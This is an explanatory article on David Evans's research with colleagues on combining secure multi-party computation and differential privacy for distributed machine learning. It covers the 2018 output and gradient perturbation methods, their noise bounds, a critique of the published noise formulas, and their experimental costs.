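# David Evans's work on privacy-preserving distributed machine learning

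## What problem does this work address, and why does it need two kinds of privacy protection?

Privacy-preserving distributed machine learning lets several organisations train one model on their combined data while each keeps its own records private. A single hospital, for example, may see too few patients with a given condition to train a reliable diagnostic model. Several hospitals together may see enough, but privacy rules often forbid them to pool their records. Banks that want to detect fraud have a similar problem.

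David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, has worked on privacy-preserving distributed machine learning since 2016 with Bargav Jayaraman, Lu Tian, Lingxiao Wang, Quanquan Gu and others. The central paper, *Distributed Learning without Distress* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2018), presents two training methods that combine secure multi-party computation (MPC), which hides the data during training, with differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about an individual from the finished model.

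Evans, who has three degrees from MIT and joined the University of Virginia in 1999, came to the problem from cryptography. From 2011, Evans published a series of papers on making secure computation faster, work that the National Science Foundation (NSF) supported with a $1.5 million grant from 2011 to 2018. According to the abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, the goal was to make such computation routine in fields like personalised genetics and medical research, and the researchers already planned techniques to audit what someone could infer from a result. The work also produced a programming language, *Obliv-C*, which extended C so that programmers could write secure protocols in a familiar form (Zahur and Evans, 2015).

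A second NSF project at Virginia, which ran from September 2017 to August 2020, addressed machine learning directly. According to its summary, titled *SaTC* on the research portal CPS-VO, the project aimed to let "mutually distrusting parties" produce a joint model without exposing their own data. The main application in the summary is analyzing health records across hospitals to find medical correlations that no single hospital could find. In December 2018, the month of the NeurIPS conference paper, Evans also published a textbook on MPC with two co-authors. In May 2019, Evans told *MIT Technology Review* that the idea of computing on data that stays secret was "an incredibly powerful one".

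### What the data owners want to compute

The 2018 methods apply to empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the model parameters that give the lowest average error on the training data. Suppose record $i$ holds a patient's measurements $x_i$ and the known diagnosis $y_i$. The model has a list of parameters $\theta$, and a loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how badly the model with those parameters does on that patient. With $n$ records in the data set $D$, training means finding the $\theta$ that minimises

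$$J_D(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda N(\theta).$$

The last term penalizes large parameters, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the training set. It also limits how far any one record can shift the parameters, which matters for privacy. Jayaraman and colleagues assume that the loss is convex and the whole objective strongly convex, so that there is a single best $\theta$. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, meets these conditions when it includes a suitable penalty.

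The sum runs over every patient at every hospital. If the hospitals could give their files to someone they all trusted, that person could carry out the minimisation. MPC lets the hospitals carry it out together without such a person.

### Computing on data that nobody sees

*A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes MPC as a way for a group to compute an agreed function of their private inputs without disclosing them. Many protocols rest on secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that are meaningless until someone combines them.

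Suppose three hospitals have 40, 25 and 70 cases of a disease and want to learn the total and nothing else. They use two servers and do all arithmetic modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits. The first hospital draws a random number, say 612, and sends it to server 1. It sends server 2 the number that brings the sum to 40, which is 428, since 612 + 428 = 1,040. The second hospital splits its 25 into 190 and 835, and the third splits its 70 into 951 and 119. Each server now holds three numbers that, on their own, carry no information about the counts. Server 1 adds its numbers and gets 753, and server 2 gets 382. Together these make 1,135, or 135 modulo 1,000, which is the correct total.

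For functions harder than sums, Evans's group mostly used garbled circuits, a two-party protocol that Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s. The two participants first write the function as a circuit of simple logic gates. One of them, the generator, picks two random keys for every wire, one standing for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, the generator then makes a table of four encrypted entries. Each entry contains a key for the gate's output wire, encrypted with a different combination of keys from the two input wires. The other participant, the evaluator, receives one key per input wire and can therefore decrypt exactly one entry in each table. The evaluator works through the whole circuit this way without learning which keys stand for 0 and which for 1, and only at the end translates the output keys into ordinary bits. The evaluator gets the keys for its own inputs through oblivious transfer,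 which prevents the generator from learning which keys the evaluator received.

For two decades, secure multi-party computation was mostly theory. Evans and colleagues write that Fairplay, the first notable general-purpose implementation, took over seven seconds to run a circuit of 4,383 gates in 2004, and that speeds have since improved by more than five orders of magnitude.

The basic protocols assume semi-honest participants, who follow the rules but try to learn what they can from every message they receive. A protocol is secure if a simulator, given only the inputs and outputs of a group of such participants, can convincingly imitate everything the group sees during the run. The group then learns nothing from the messages beyond what it could work out from its own inputs and outputs. The assumption allows for participants who pool what they have seen, but not for a hospital that feeds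 in made-up data or departs from the protocol.

### Why hiding the inputs is not enough

The security definition protects everything except the output, which can reveal private information even when the cryptography works perfectly. In the example, the first two hospitals can share their counts, subtract 40 and 25 from 135, and learn that the third has 70 cases. Or suppose that the hospitals repeat the count a week later, after one new patient has registered, and get 136. Anyone who can identify the new patient then knows their diagnosis.

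A trained model contains much more information than a count. Jayaraman and colleagues point to attacks that recover features of individual training records from a model's parameters, or establish that a given person's record was in the training data. They note that MPC does not protect against these attacks.

Differential privacy addresses this by making the output random. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the randomised procedure that turns a data set into a published result. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

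$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Someone who sees the result can then hardly tell whether it came from $D$ or $D'$, and so learns little about the record in which they differ. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. One record can raise that probability by a factor of up to about 1.1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 2.7 at $\varepsilon=1$, and about 22,000 at $\varepsilon=10$, which is close to no protection. The failure probability $\delta$ is a small amount by which the probability may exceed this bound, and it is zero in the strictest version.

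The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity $\Delta$, the most that changing one record can change the quantity to be released. For a count, $\Delta$ is 1. For a list of model parameters, it is the greatest distance the whole list can move. The Laplace mechanism adds noise $z$ from a distribution whose density is proportional to $e^{-|z|/b}$, with $b=\Delta/\varepsilon$. For a count, this works because one patient more or less shifts the true answer by at most $\Delta$, and a shift of that size changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/b}=e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the hospitals would publish 135 plus noise whose average size is 2, and a result of 136 would no longer reveal the new patient.

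The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from a normal distribution instead. The tails of a normal curve fall off so fast that the ratio between two shifted curves has no upper limit far from the centre, so the mechanism needs a $\delta$ above zero to cover those rare outcomes. For small $\varepsilon$, a standard deviation of roughly $\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}/\varepsilon$ is enough. The mechanism has an advantage when a procedure releases many noisy results in a row, as training in many small steps does.

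### Why noise alone is not enough either

The hospitals could also skip the cryptography. Each would add noise to its own count and publish the result, and anyone could add up the three. Because each count is exposed on its own, though, each needs as much noise as the total would have needed. The three errors partly cancel, but the sum's error is still about 1.7 times as large as if noise had been added once, to the total. For $m$ hospitals the factor is $\sqrt{m}$, so a hundred hospitals would have ten times the necessary error. The same thing happens when data owners add noise to their local models or training steps before sharing them.

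Noise has to be added only once if it goes into the total before anyone sees the total. A trusted centre could do this, and so can a secure multi-party computation (MPC) protocol. In *SoK* (2025), a survey of work that combines MPC and differential privacy, Meisingseth and Rechberger describe the two fields' goals as "essentially orthogonal". Following the cryptographers Beimel, Nissim and Omri, they say that MPC is about how to compute something privately, while differential privacy is about what one can privately compute. According to the survey, MPC lets the data owners jointly imitate the trusted centre with no loss of accuracy compared with a real one.

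### The first step: averaging local models in secret

The Virginia group began with cryptographic protection. In December 2016, Tian, Jayaraman and colleagues presented *Aggregating Private Sparse Learning Models Using Multi-Party Computation* at a NeurIPS workshop. The paper proposed that each data owner train a model locally and that only the averaging take place under encryption. This takes far fewer computing resources than running the whole training as a secure computation.

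Their model was sparse linear discriminant analysis, which sorts patients into two groups by a weighted sum of their measurements and sets most of the weights to zero. Sparsity helps when there are many measurements and few patients, but the penalty that pushes weights towards zero gives every local model a systematic error, or bias. Averaging the local models cancels random errors but does not remove this bias.

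Each owner therefore corrects its weights before sharing them. Write $\hat\beta$ for the local weights, $\hat\Sigma$ for the estimated covariance matrix of the measurements, $\hat\mu_d$ for the estimated difference between the two group averages, and $\hat\Theta$ for an estimate of the inverse of the covariance matrix. The corrected weights are

$$\tilde\beta=\hat\beta-\hat\Theta^{\top}(\hat\Sigma\hat\beta-\hat\mu_d).$$

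Ideal weights would make the bracket zero. The bracket measures how far the local weights miss, and $\hat\Theta$ turns the miss into a correction.

The owner then multiplies the corrected weights by $10^8$, drops the remaining fraction, and splits the resulting whole numbers into two random-looking shares, using bitwise XOR instead of the addition in the example above. One share goes to each of two servers. The servers recombine the shares and average the models inside a garbled circuit written in Obliv-C. After small weights are set to zero, every owner receives the joint model. Neither server sees any local model unless the two collude, in which case they could combine their shares and read every hospital's weights.

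Tian and colleagues tested their method on real data from 920 heart disease patients at four hospitals, with 13 attributes per patient. They trained on a random half of the data, tested on the other half, and repeated this ten times. A model trained on the pooled data misclassified 20.8% of the test patients, compared with 32.9% for naive averaging of the uncorrected local models and 22.0% for their method. In a test half of 460 patients, those rates amount to about 96, 151 and 101 mistakes. The gap between pooled training and their method is no larger than the margins of variation they report for the two figures.

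On synthetic data, they varied the number of owners from 20 to 100, with 200 records each. The error of naive averaging stayed at about 0.24 regardless of the number of owners, as expected if bias was the problem. The error was about 0.18 for the corrected average and about 0.17 for pooled training. Computing the corrected average without encryption gave identical error rates throughout, so the secure computation, which took under two seconds, did not reduce accuracy.

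These experiments are preliminary, and the real data set is small. A bigger problem is that the owners received the averaged model without any added noise, so nothing limited what it might reveal about a patient. Tian and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested adding noise inside the secure computation, which they expected to need less noise than protecting each local model separately. They left both adding the noise and measuring the leakage to future work.

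Evans's other learning paper from this period has the same limit, although it does much more under encryption. In *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Linear Regression on High-Dimensional Data*, Gascón, Schoppmann and colleagues (2017) considered owners who hold different columns about the same people, for instance medical records in one institution and tax records in another. No owner can train a useful local model in that case, because the model has to relate columns held by different owners. The protocol first computes the products between columns of different owners, using a special-purpose method that is much faster than a plain garbled circuit, and then solves the resulting system of equations in a garbled circuit. With a million records, one such product took over 90 minutes in a plain garbled circuit, whereas the complete system could handle a million records and a hundred features in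 under an hour. The owners then learn the exact regression coefficients, up to rounding, with no noise added. Gascón and colleagues called protection of the finished model an "orthogonal" concern and planned to combine MPC with differential privacy in later work.

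## How can data owners add less noise and keep the same guarantee?

In 2018, Jayaraman and colleagues presented two methods that combine the two protections. In output perturbation, each data owner trains a model alone, and a secure computation averages the models and adds noise once. In gradient perturbation, the owners train one model together in many small steps, and the secure computation adds noise at every step. Both methods combine the owners' contributions before adding noise. One patient's record has much less influence on the combined result than on a single hospital's, so less noise can hide it.

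Calculating that influence requires some assumptions. Every record, written as a list of numbers, has length at most 1. The loss is convex and also $G$-Lipschitz, meaning its gradient (the list of its slopes, one per parameter) has length at most $G$ on any single record. The loss is also $L$-smooth, so its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move. The whole objective is $\lambda$-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola whose curvature is the penalty weight $\lambda$.

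The experiments set $G=1$, and a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Jayaraman and colleagues asked how to prove that this is allowed. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2011) gives the answer for logistic regression, which is that neither the slope of the logistic loss nor the length of a record exceeds 1. In the regression experiments, the slope of the squared error grows with the error, so $G=1$ holds only if something keeps the prediction errors small.

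### Training first and adding noise once

Suppose that $m$ hospitals take part and that hospital $j$ has $n_j$ records. Output perturbation then has four steps:

1. Each hospital finds the parameters $\hat\theta^{(j)}$ that minimise the objective on its own records.
2. It splits them into secret shares, as in the group's 2016 method.
3. A secure computation averages the $m$ models, draws a random noise vector $\eta$ and adds it to the average.
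4. The hospitals learn only the noisy average, $\hat\theta^{\text{priv}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_j\hat\theta^{(j)}+\eta$.

The amount of noise follows from an argument that Chaudhuri and colleagues made for a single data set. Hospital $j$'s objective averages over $n_j$ patients. Replacing one patient with another changes its gradient at any point by at most $2G/n_j$, because the gradient loses one patient's contribution and gains another's. The gradient was zero at the old best parameters, so it is now at most $2G/n_j$ there. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least $\lambda$ for every unit of distance from the new best parameters, so the old and new best parameters are at most $2G/(n_j\lambda)$ apart.

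Averaging divides this shift by $m$. The worst case is a patient at the hospital with the fewest records, $n_{(1)}$, which gives a sensitivity of $2G/(mn_{(1)}\lambda)$. Dividing by the privacy budget gives the noise scale in Theorem 3.1 of the 2018 paper:

$$b=\frac{2G}{m\,n_{(1)}\,\lambda\,\varepsilon}.$$

Pathak, Rane and Raj had already used this design in 2010. In *Multiparty Differential Privacy via Aggregation of Locally Trained Classifiers*, they averaged local models securely and added a single noise vector to the average. They added $m$ times as much noise as the 2018 proof requires (100 times as much for 100 hospitals), because they assumed in their privacy proof that changing a record moves the average as far as it moves one hospital's model. The 2018 gain therefore comes from the tighter proof. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute it to adding the noise inside the secure computation,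 but Pathak's group had already done that.

Where the noise is added does matter when the alternative is adding it locally, which would make the average $\sqrt m$ times noisier, as it did with the hospitals' counts. A second reviewer wondered why the paper kept saying the noise was added "inside" the secure computation when "after" aggregation would describe the benefit better. According to the review, Jayaraman and colleagues replied that what matters is the order of the two steps, that is, whether aggregation comes before the noise or after it, and the reviewer agreed.

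Less noise does not remove the whole loss of accuracy. Theorem 3.2 bounds how far the released model's training objective can lie above that of the best model for the pooled data. Without constants and logarithms, and with $d$ for the number of parameters, the bound is

$$\frac{G^2(\lambda+L)}{n_{(1)}^2\lambda^2}\left(m^2+\frac{d^2}{m^2\varepsilon^2}+\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The term with $\varepsilon^2$ comes from the noise. The $m^2$ term comes from averaging separately trained models and would remain even if nobody added noise. If a fixed number of records is spread evenly, so that $n_{(1)}=n/m$, the noise term stays the same as the number of owners $m$ grows, while the averaging term grows as $m^4$. This is only an upper bound, but it explains why output perturbation suits a few large hospitals better than a thousand small clinics.

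### Adding noise at every step

Gradient perturbation avoids the averaging problem because the owners never train separate models. They all start from the same parameters. At each of $T$ steps, every owner computes the average gradient on its own records. The secure computation averages these gradients, adds normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each coordinate, and reveals the result. Each owner then subtracts $1/L$ times the noisy gradient from the parameters.

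Replacing one patient changes a hospital's average gradient by at most $2G/n_j$, and so changes the joint gradient by at most $\Delta=2G/(mn_{(1)})$. This time the bound does not depend on $\lambda$, because the penalty term does not depend on the data. However, the hospitals publish $T$ noisy gradients, and each reveals a little about the same patients.

To add up these small leaks, Jayaraman and colleagues use zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a variant that the computer scientists Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke proposed in 2016. It starts from the privacy loss, which measures how strongly an outcome $o$ points to data set $D$ rather than its neighbour $D'$:

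$$Z=\log\frac{P[M(D)=o]}{P[M(D')=o]}.$$

Ordinary $\varepsilon$-differential privacy requires that $Z$ never exceed $\varepsilon$. A procedure satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if, for every $\alpha>1$,

$$E\left[e^{(\alpha-1)Z}\right]\le e^{(\alpha-1)\alpha\rho}.$$

Large losses are then possible but very unlikely. Bun and Steinke proved three rules that make $\rho$ easy to work with. Adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to a quantity with sensitivity $\Delta$ gives $\rho=\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. When a procedure releases several results, their values of $\rho$ add up. Finally, $\rho$-zCDP implies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy with $\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$.

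The noise bound in Theorem 3.4 follows in three lines. One step costs

$$\rho=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(\frac{2G}{mn_{(1)}}\right)^2=\frac{2G^2}{m^2n_{(1)}^2\sigma^2}.$$

All $T$ steps cost $T\rho$. Setting $T\rho+2\sqrt{T\rho\log(1/\delta)}=\varepsilon$ and ignoring the first term, which is small, gives $\rho\approx\varepsilon^2/(4T\log(1/\delta))$, and so

$$\sigma^2=\frac{8G^2\,T\log(1/\delta)}{m^2n_{(1)}^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

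The ignored term makes the guarantee slightly weaker than stated. For a stated $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 and $\delta=0.001$, the true $\varepsilon$ is about 0.509, and adding about 2% more noise would correct the difference. The approximation gets worse as $\varepsilon$ grows.

The standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise grows with $\sqrt T$. If the owners instead split $\varepsilon$ evenly among the steps and added up the parts, it would grow with $T$. Over 100 steps, the noise would increase by a factor of 100 rather than 10.

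A third reviewer pointed out that the theorem covers only the final model $\theta_T$, although the participants see every intermediate one, and asked what they could learn from those. Corollary 3.5 of the published paper addresses this by showing that the model after $t$ steps is $(\sqrt{t/T}\,\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private. After 25 of 100 steps, for instance, the hospitals have used half of their final $\varepsilon$. The values of $\rho$ add up over the whole sequence of releases, so the $\varepsilon$ guarantee still holds if a curious hospital keeps every intermediate model and studies them together.

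Ignoring constants and logarithms, Theorem 3.6 gives this method an accuracy bound of $G^2Ld/(m^2n_{(1)}^2\lambda^2\varepsilon^2)$. When the data sets are equal in size, $mn_{(1)}$ is the total number of records, so the number of owners has no separate effect on the bound. For predictions about new people from the same population, Theorems 3.3 and 3.7 add a term proportional to $1/(\lambda n)$ to the two methods' bounds. Some error of that size remains even without privacy, because any training set is finite.

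### How much noise this saves

For gradients, the natural comparison is a system in which participants add noise independently. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, Shokri and Shmatikov (2015) let participants train neural networks separately and share a chosen fraction of their gradients, with differential privacy applied to each participant's updates. Jayaraman and colleagues object that this system's privacy budget applies to each parameter rather than to the entire training, so the total becomes huge. In their own comparison, they applied zCDP to local gradient noise, which benefits that method.

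The table uses their example of 100 owners with 500 records each, $\lambda=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, $G=1$ and $T=100$. The last column is recalculated from Theorem 3.4 with $\delta=0.001$.

| Method | Published formula | Published value | With Theorem 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | $2G/(n_{(1)}\lambda\varepsilon)$ | 0.8 | – |
| Local output noise | $2G/(\sqrt m\,n_{(1)}\lambda\varepsilon)$ | 0.08 | – |
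| Output perturbation (2018) | $2G/(m\,n_{(1)}\lambda\varepsilon)$ | 0.008 | – |
| Local gradient noise | $\sqrt{2T}\,G/(\sqrt m\,n_{(1)}\varepsilon)$ | 0.00566 | 0.030 |
| Gradient perturbation (2018) | $\sqrt{2T}\,G/(m\,n_{(1)}\varepsilon)$ | 0.00057 | 0.0030 |

The published gradient figures are too small. Their formula omits a factor of $2\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ that the theorem contains, which is about 5.3 at the $\delta$ of the paper's experiments. The omission affects both gradient rows equally, so the tenfold advantage over local gradient noise stands. The comparison with the output methods changes, however. In the published figures, even local gradient noise looks smaller than the noise of output perturbation, but with the missing factor it is almost four times larger. (The comparison is loose in any case, since one method adds noise once to finished parameters and the other adds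 it to a gradient 100 times.)

Jayaraman and colleagues also list the spread of 1,000 simulated noise draws for each method, and the simulated gradient noise lacks the same factor. If they drew the noise for their accuracy tests the same way, the models had an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.9, not the stated 0.5.

The Laplace noise raises a similar question. The proof measures how far the parameters move as a straight-line (Euclidean) distance, so it needs a noise vector whose density is proportional to $e^{-\|\eta\|/b}$, where $\|\eta\|$ is the vector's length. Chaudhuri and colleagues specify this noise. Drawing a separate Laplace number for each of $d$ parameters instead protects against a given sum of absolute changes, which can be up to $\sqrt d$ times the Euclidean distance. With 122 parameters, as in the paper's classification tests, a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 could then actually be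 as high as 5.5. Noise of the correct shape would have a standard deviation almost eight times larger in each coordinate.

The 2018 paper writes the noise only as "Lap". Its simulated spreads, such as 0.0122 for a scale of 0.008, fit one-dimensional Laplace draws, but they do not show how the experiments drew whole vectors. The type of distance also came up in the reviews, where the second reviewer doubted that the comparison with Pathak and colleagues was fair, because they had bounded the sum of absolute changes. Their proof is missing a division by $m$ whichever type of distance is used.

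### Why nobody may know the noise

Anyone who knows the noise vector can subtract it from the published model and recover the exact average, so the third reviewer asked the authors to specify who generates it. Pathak and colleagues had anticipated this risk with a protocol in which every owner draws a noise vector and an encrypted selection uses only the vector from the owner with the smallest data set, without revealing whose it was. But that owner still knows its own vector and can remove the noise if it guesses that it has the fewest records.

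Jayaraman and colleagues have the owners generate the noise jointly inside the secure computation. *Training Differentially Private Models with Secure Multiparty Computation* (Pentyala, Railsback and colleagues, 2022) later described how to do this for noise with the correct distribution. Every participant contributes random bits, which the protocol combines with XOR into random numbers that nobody knows. Working entirely on secret shares, it uses these numbers to compute $d$ normally distributed values and scales them to a vector of length 1, which points in a random direction. It then draws a length separately, as the sum of $d$ exponentially distributed numbers times the noise scale, multiplies the vector by that length, and adds the result to the model. Only the noisy model becomes public.

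Each owner can instead add part of the noise locally, which takes less computation. Suppose the total needs variance $\sigma^2$. If all $m$ owners add independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2/m$, the parts sum to the right amount. But owners who collude can share their parts and subtract them from the result. With only $k$ honest owners, the remaining noise has variance $k\sigma^2/m$, which is too little. To be safe, every owner must add noise with variance $\sigma^2/k$, and the standard deviation of the noise in the published result is then $\sqrt{m/k}$ times what is necessary. For 100 owners of whom 50 are honest, this factor is 1.4. If only one is honest, it is 10, because each owner must add the full variance $\sigma^2$.

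If the noise is generated in secret, an honest hospital is protected by the full amount of noise even if all the others collude, as long as the underlying protocol withstands that collusion. The two-server arrangement from 2016 fails if the servers collude, so owners who fear widespread collusion need a many-party protocol that protects even a single honest participant.

Researchers have not settled the choice between partial and secret noise. Franzese, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Noise Sampling for Differentially Private Collaborative Learning*, describe the same trade-off between extra noise and extra computation and try to make secret sampling more efficient. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) instead presents CafCor, an algorithm that uses randomness shared among the participants to add correlated noise. CafCor comes close to the accuracy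 possible with a trusted centre, even if malicious participants collude with the server.

In the 2018 paper, Jayaraman and colleagues also cite collusion as an objection to an earlier gradient method. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2012), in *A Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithm for Multiparty Classification*, had already optimised the owners' joint objective directly, with accuracy guarantees that do not depend on the number of owners or their relative sizes. The first reviewer of the 2018 paper found its gradient method similar and asked for a comparison, which the published version includes. Jayaraman and colleagues argue that the older method relies on a trusted third party and on noise from each owner, which colluding owners can subtract. They add that it needs a second source of noise that uses up a budget of $\varepsilon$ at every step. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, simply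 adding the budgets over the 1,500 steps of their experiments would give a total of 750.

### When the data sets differ in size

Jayaraman and colleagues describe their noise as roughly inversely proportional to the size of the entire data set. That is true only if all owners hold about the same number of records, because the formulas contain $m\,n_{(1)}$ rather than $n$. If nine hospitals have 10,000 records each and one clinic has 100, they have 90,100 records in total, but $m\,n_{(1)}$ is only 1,000. They must therefore add about 90 times as much noise as they would if it depended on the total. Leaving the clinic out would raise $m\,n_{(1)}$ to 90,000 and remove nearly all of the excess.

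The clinic has this effect because every owner counts equally in the average, which gives each of its patients 100 times the weight of a patient elsewhere. Pathak and colleagues, whose method also sets the noise by the size of the smallest data set, divided 32,561 census records among five owners. As they relaxed the privacy budget, the test error fell faster with an even split than when the smallest owner had only 10% or 15% of the data.

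Weighting each owner by its number of records would solve the problem. A patient at hospital $j$ can shift the local model by $2G/(n_j\lambda)$, and the hospital's weight in the average would be $n_j/n$. Each patient could therefore shift the average by $2G/(n\lambda)$, whichever hospital they attend. The same reasoning gives $2G/n$ for gradients.

Chase, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues had already published this idea for gradients a year earlier, in *Private Collaborative Neural Network Learning* (2017), which combined secure computation with differential privacy. As the third reviewer pointed out, the data owners in that work jointly compute the sum of all gradients and the total number of records, so the noise depends on the size of the joint data set rather than the smallest one. In the published paper, Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that Chase and colleagues achieve a similar noise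 bound. They reply that the earlier work covers only the convex case, while theirs gives a tighter accuracy bound under strong convexity, and that it does not use zCDP to add up the privacy loss. Neither difference helps the nine hospitals and the clinic, which would need far less noise per step with the earlier method.

After reading the authors' response, the third reviewer raised the paper's rating and agreed that it was somewhat novel, though less than the authors claimed. The second reviewer liked the paper but also described its results as small adaptations of known techniques.

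## How accurate are the models, and what does the secure computation cost?

In tests on public data, Jayaraman and colleagues found that both methods can produce models nearly as accurate as one trained on the pooled records without privacy protection. The methods differ much more in how much secure computation they need. Output perturbation needs one secure computation, while gradient perturbation needs one for every training step. In both methods, drawing the noise takes most of the time.

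### The 2018 experiments

The classification task used KDDCup99, a collection of about five million network connections. A logistic regression model used 122 features to predict whether a connection was part of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with traffic. The regression task used KDDCup98, which describes about 200,000 American veterans. A ridge regression model (linear regression with a penalty on large parameters) used 95 features to predict how many dollars each person would donate. For each task, the researchers drew 70,000 records at random and used 50,000 for training and 20,000 for testing.

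They divided the training records among 100, 1,000 or 50,000 owners, who held 500, 50 or one record each. The privacy budget was $\varepsilon=0.5$ with $\delta=0.001$, the penalty weight $\lambda$ was 0.001, and gradient descent ran for up to 1,500 steps.

Two measures compare each private model $\theta$ with $\theta^*$, the best non-private model for the pooled data. The optimality gap, $J(\theta)-J(\theta^*)$, is how far the private model's objective on the training data exceeds the minimum. The relative accuracy loss is the difference between the two models in accuracy on the test data, or in mean squared error for the regression task.

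With 1,000 owners, gradient perturbation reached an optimality gap on the order of 0.001 on the classification task within 500 steps. Its relative accuracy loss fell to the order of 0.0001 within 200 steps, or 2 to 20 additional mistakes on the 20,000 test connections. Output perturbation had results in the same range. On the regression task, gradient perturbation reached a gap on the order of 0.001 and an accuracy loss on the order of 0.01. Output perturbation did worse there because of how the data was split, but it beat the older methods of combining local models by orders of magnitude.

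One of those older methods, local objective perturbation, adds noise to the function that each owner minimises instead of to the trained parameters. In the researchers' comparison, it needed no more noise than output perturbation. But each owner then finds the best parameters for a randomly altered function, and the alteration is larger when the local data sets are smaller.

The gradient method by Rajkumar and Agarwal came close to the two new methods in accuracy, but it is not directly comparable because it uses the full privacy budget again at every step. Jayaraman and colleagues label its curve "Violates the privacy budget" in their conference slides.

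The results for output perturbation also suggest how the experiments drew the Laplace noise, which the published formula does not specify. With 50,000 records and $\lambda=0.001$, the noise scale $b$ is 0.08. Because the objective is strongly convex, moving the parameters a distance $r$ from their optimum raises it by at least $\lambda r^2/2$. Noise with the distribution the privacy proof requires has an average squared length of $d(d+1)b^2$, or about 96 for $d=122$ parameters, so the optimality gap would be at least 0.048 on average. If the researchers drew a separate Laplace number for each parameter, the average squared length would be only $2db^2$, about 1.6, and the gap could be as small as 0.0008.

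The reported range fits only the separate draws, so the classification models that used output perturbation probably had weaker protection than stated, with an $\varepsilon$ of up to 5.5. Their accuracy at a true $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 is unknown. For gradient perturbation, a similar rough calculation with the noise from Theorem 3.4 gives a gap of about 0.004, so the published result is compatible with the correct amount of noise.

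### One secure computation or 1,500

A NeurIPS reviewer asked why gradient perturbation usually did better than output perturbation. The main reason is that gradient perturbation loses less when the data is split among owners. If all owners hold the same number of records, the average of their gradients equals the gradient for the pooled data, and the amount of noise is the same however the data is split. Training with gradient perturbation is therefore statistically identical with 100 owners and with 50,000.

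Output perturbation averages finished models, and a model trained on very few records can be poor. If each owner has only one patient, logistic regression with a standard squared penalty produces parameters that are a multiple of that patient's measurements, positive or negative depending on the diagnosis. The average of these models reflects little more than the difference between the typical sick patient and the typical healthy one. It contains almost no information about how the measurements vary together, which a model trained on the pooled data would use.

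Output perturbation, however, is much easier to run. Each hospital trains on its own computers, submits 122 secret-shared numbers once, and can then go offline. Gradient perturbation requires every hospital to stay available for all 1,500 steps, and each step can finish only when the slowest participant does. The small clinics that most need gradient perturbation for its accuracy would therefore also find the 1,500 joint computations hardest to organise.

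### Drawing noise inside the secure computation

Adding up secret numbers is cheap, but drawing random noise that nobody knows is not. Once the participants have jointly generated random numbers $u$, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, they have to turn them into noise of the right distribution while everything stays encrypted. For Laplace noise with scale $b$, one formula is enough:

$$z=-b\,\operatorname{sgn}(u-\tfrac12)\,\ln\left(1-2\left|u-\tfrac12\right|\right).$$

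An ordinary computer can compute the logarithm in a tiny fraction of a second, but a garbled circuit needs a great many gates to do it.

The same four researchers measured the cost in a follow-up paper. Wang, Jayaraman and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization*, used Obliv-C and drew Gaussian noise with the ratio-of-uniforms method. It takes two uniform numbers and computes

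$$x=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{e}}\;\frac{2u_2-1}{u_1}.$$

If $x^2\le-4\ln u_1$, then $x$ is a valid draw from the standard normal distribution. Otherwise the protocol discards it and tries again. About 73% of attempts succeed.

One secure aggregation with noise took 18 seconds for five owners and a gradient with 123 entries, and 3.5 seconds for a gradient with 22 entries. The larger gradient's circuit had 53.6 million gates, or about 435,000 per entry, and the two computing parties exchanged more than 1.6 gigabytes. Wang and colleagues found that the aggregation accounted for only a small fraction of the time. They also tested a protocol that runs the circuit twice with the two parties' roles exchanged, which raised the time from 18 to 21.5 seconds. This protocol protects against a party that breaks the rules, except that such a party can learn one bit of information.

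These figures give a rough estimate of the time and data transfer the 2018 methods would need. At 18 seconds per step, 1,500 steps of gradient perturbation would take 7.5 hours and transfer about 2.5 terabytes. Output perturbation would take about 18 seconds if its noise takes as long to draw as the noise for one step of gradient perturbation.

Owners who do not want to rely on two computing parties can all join the computation themselves, but this is considerably slower. Franzese and colleagues tested this with a protocol that stays secure even if all participants but one collude, as long as they follow its rules. On a local network with 16 participants, earlier methods took 12.78 or 50.17 seconds to draw one noise value, depending on the type of encryption. Their method took 0.06 seconds.

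The method replaces the formulas with table lookups. Suppose the noise should be 0 with probability 0.4, and 1 or −1 with probability 0.3 each. A table with four 0s, three 1s and three −1s gives this distribution if the participants pick one of its ten entries at random, without learning which. Realistic noise would need an enormous table, so Franzese and colleagues combine draws from several smaller ones. The error of this approximation shrinks exponentially with the number of tables.

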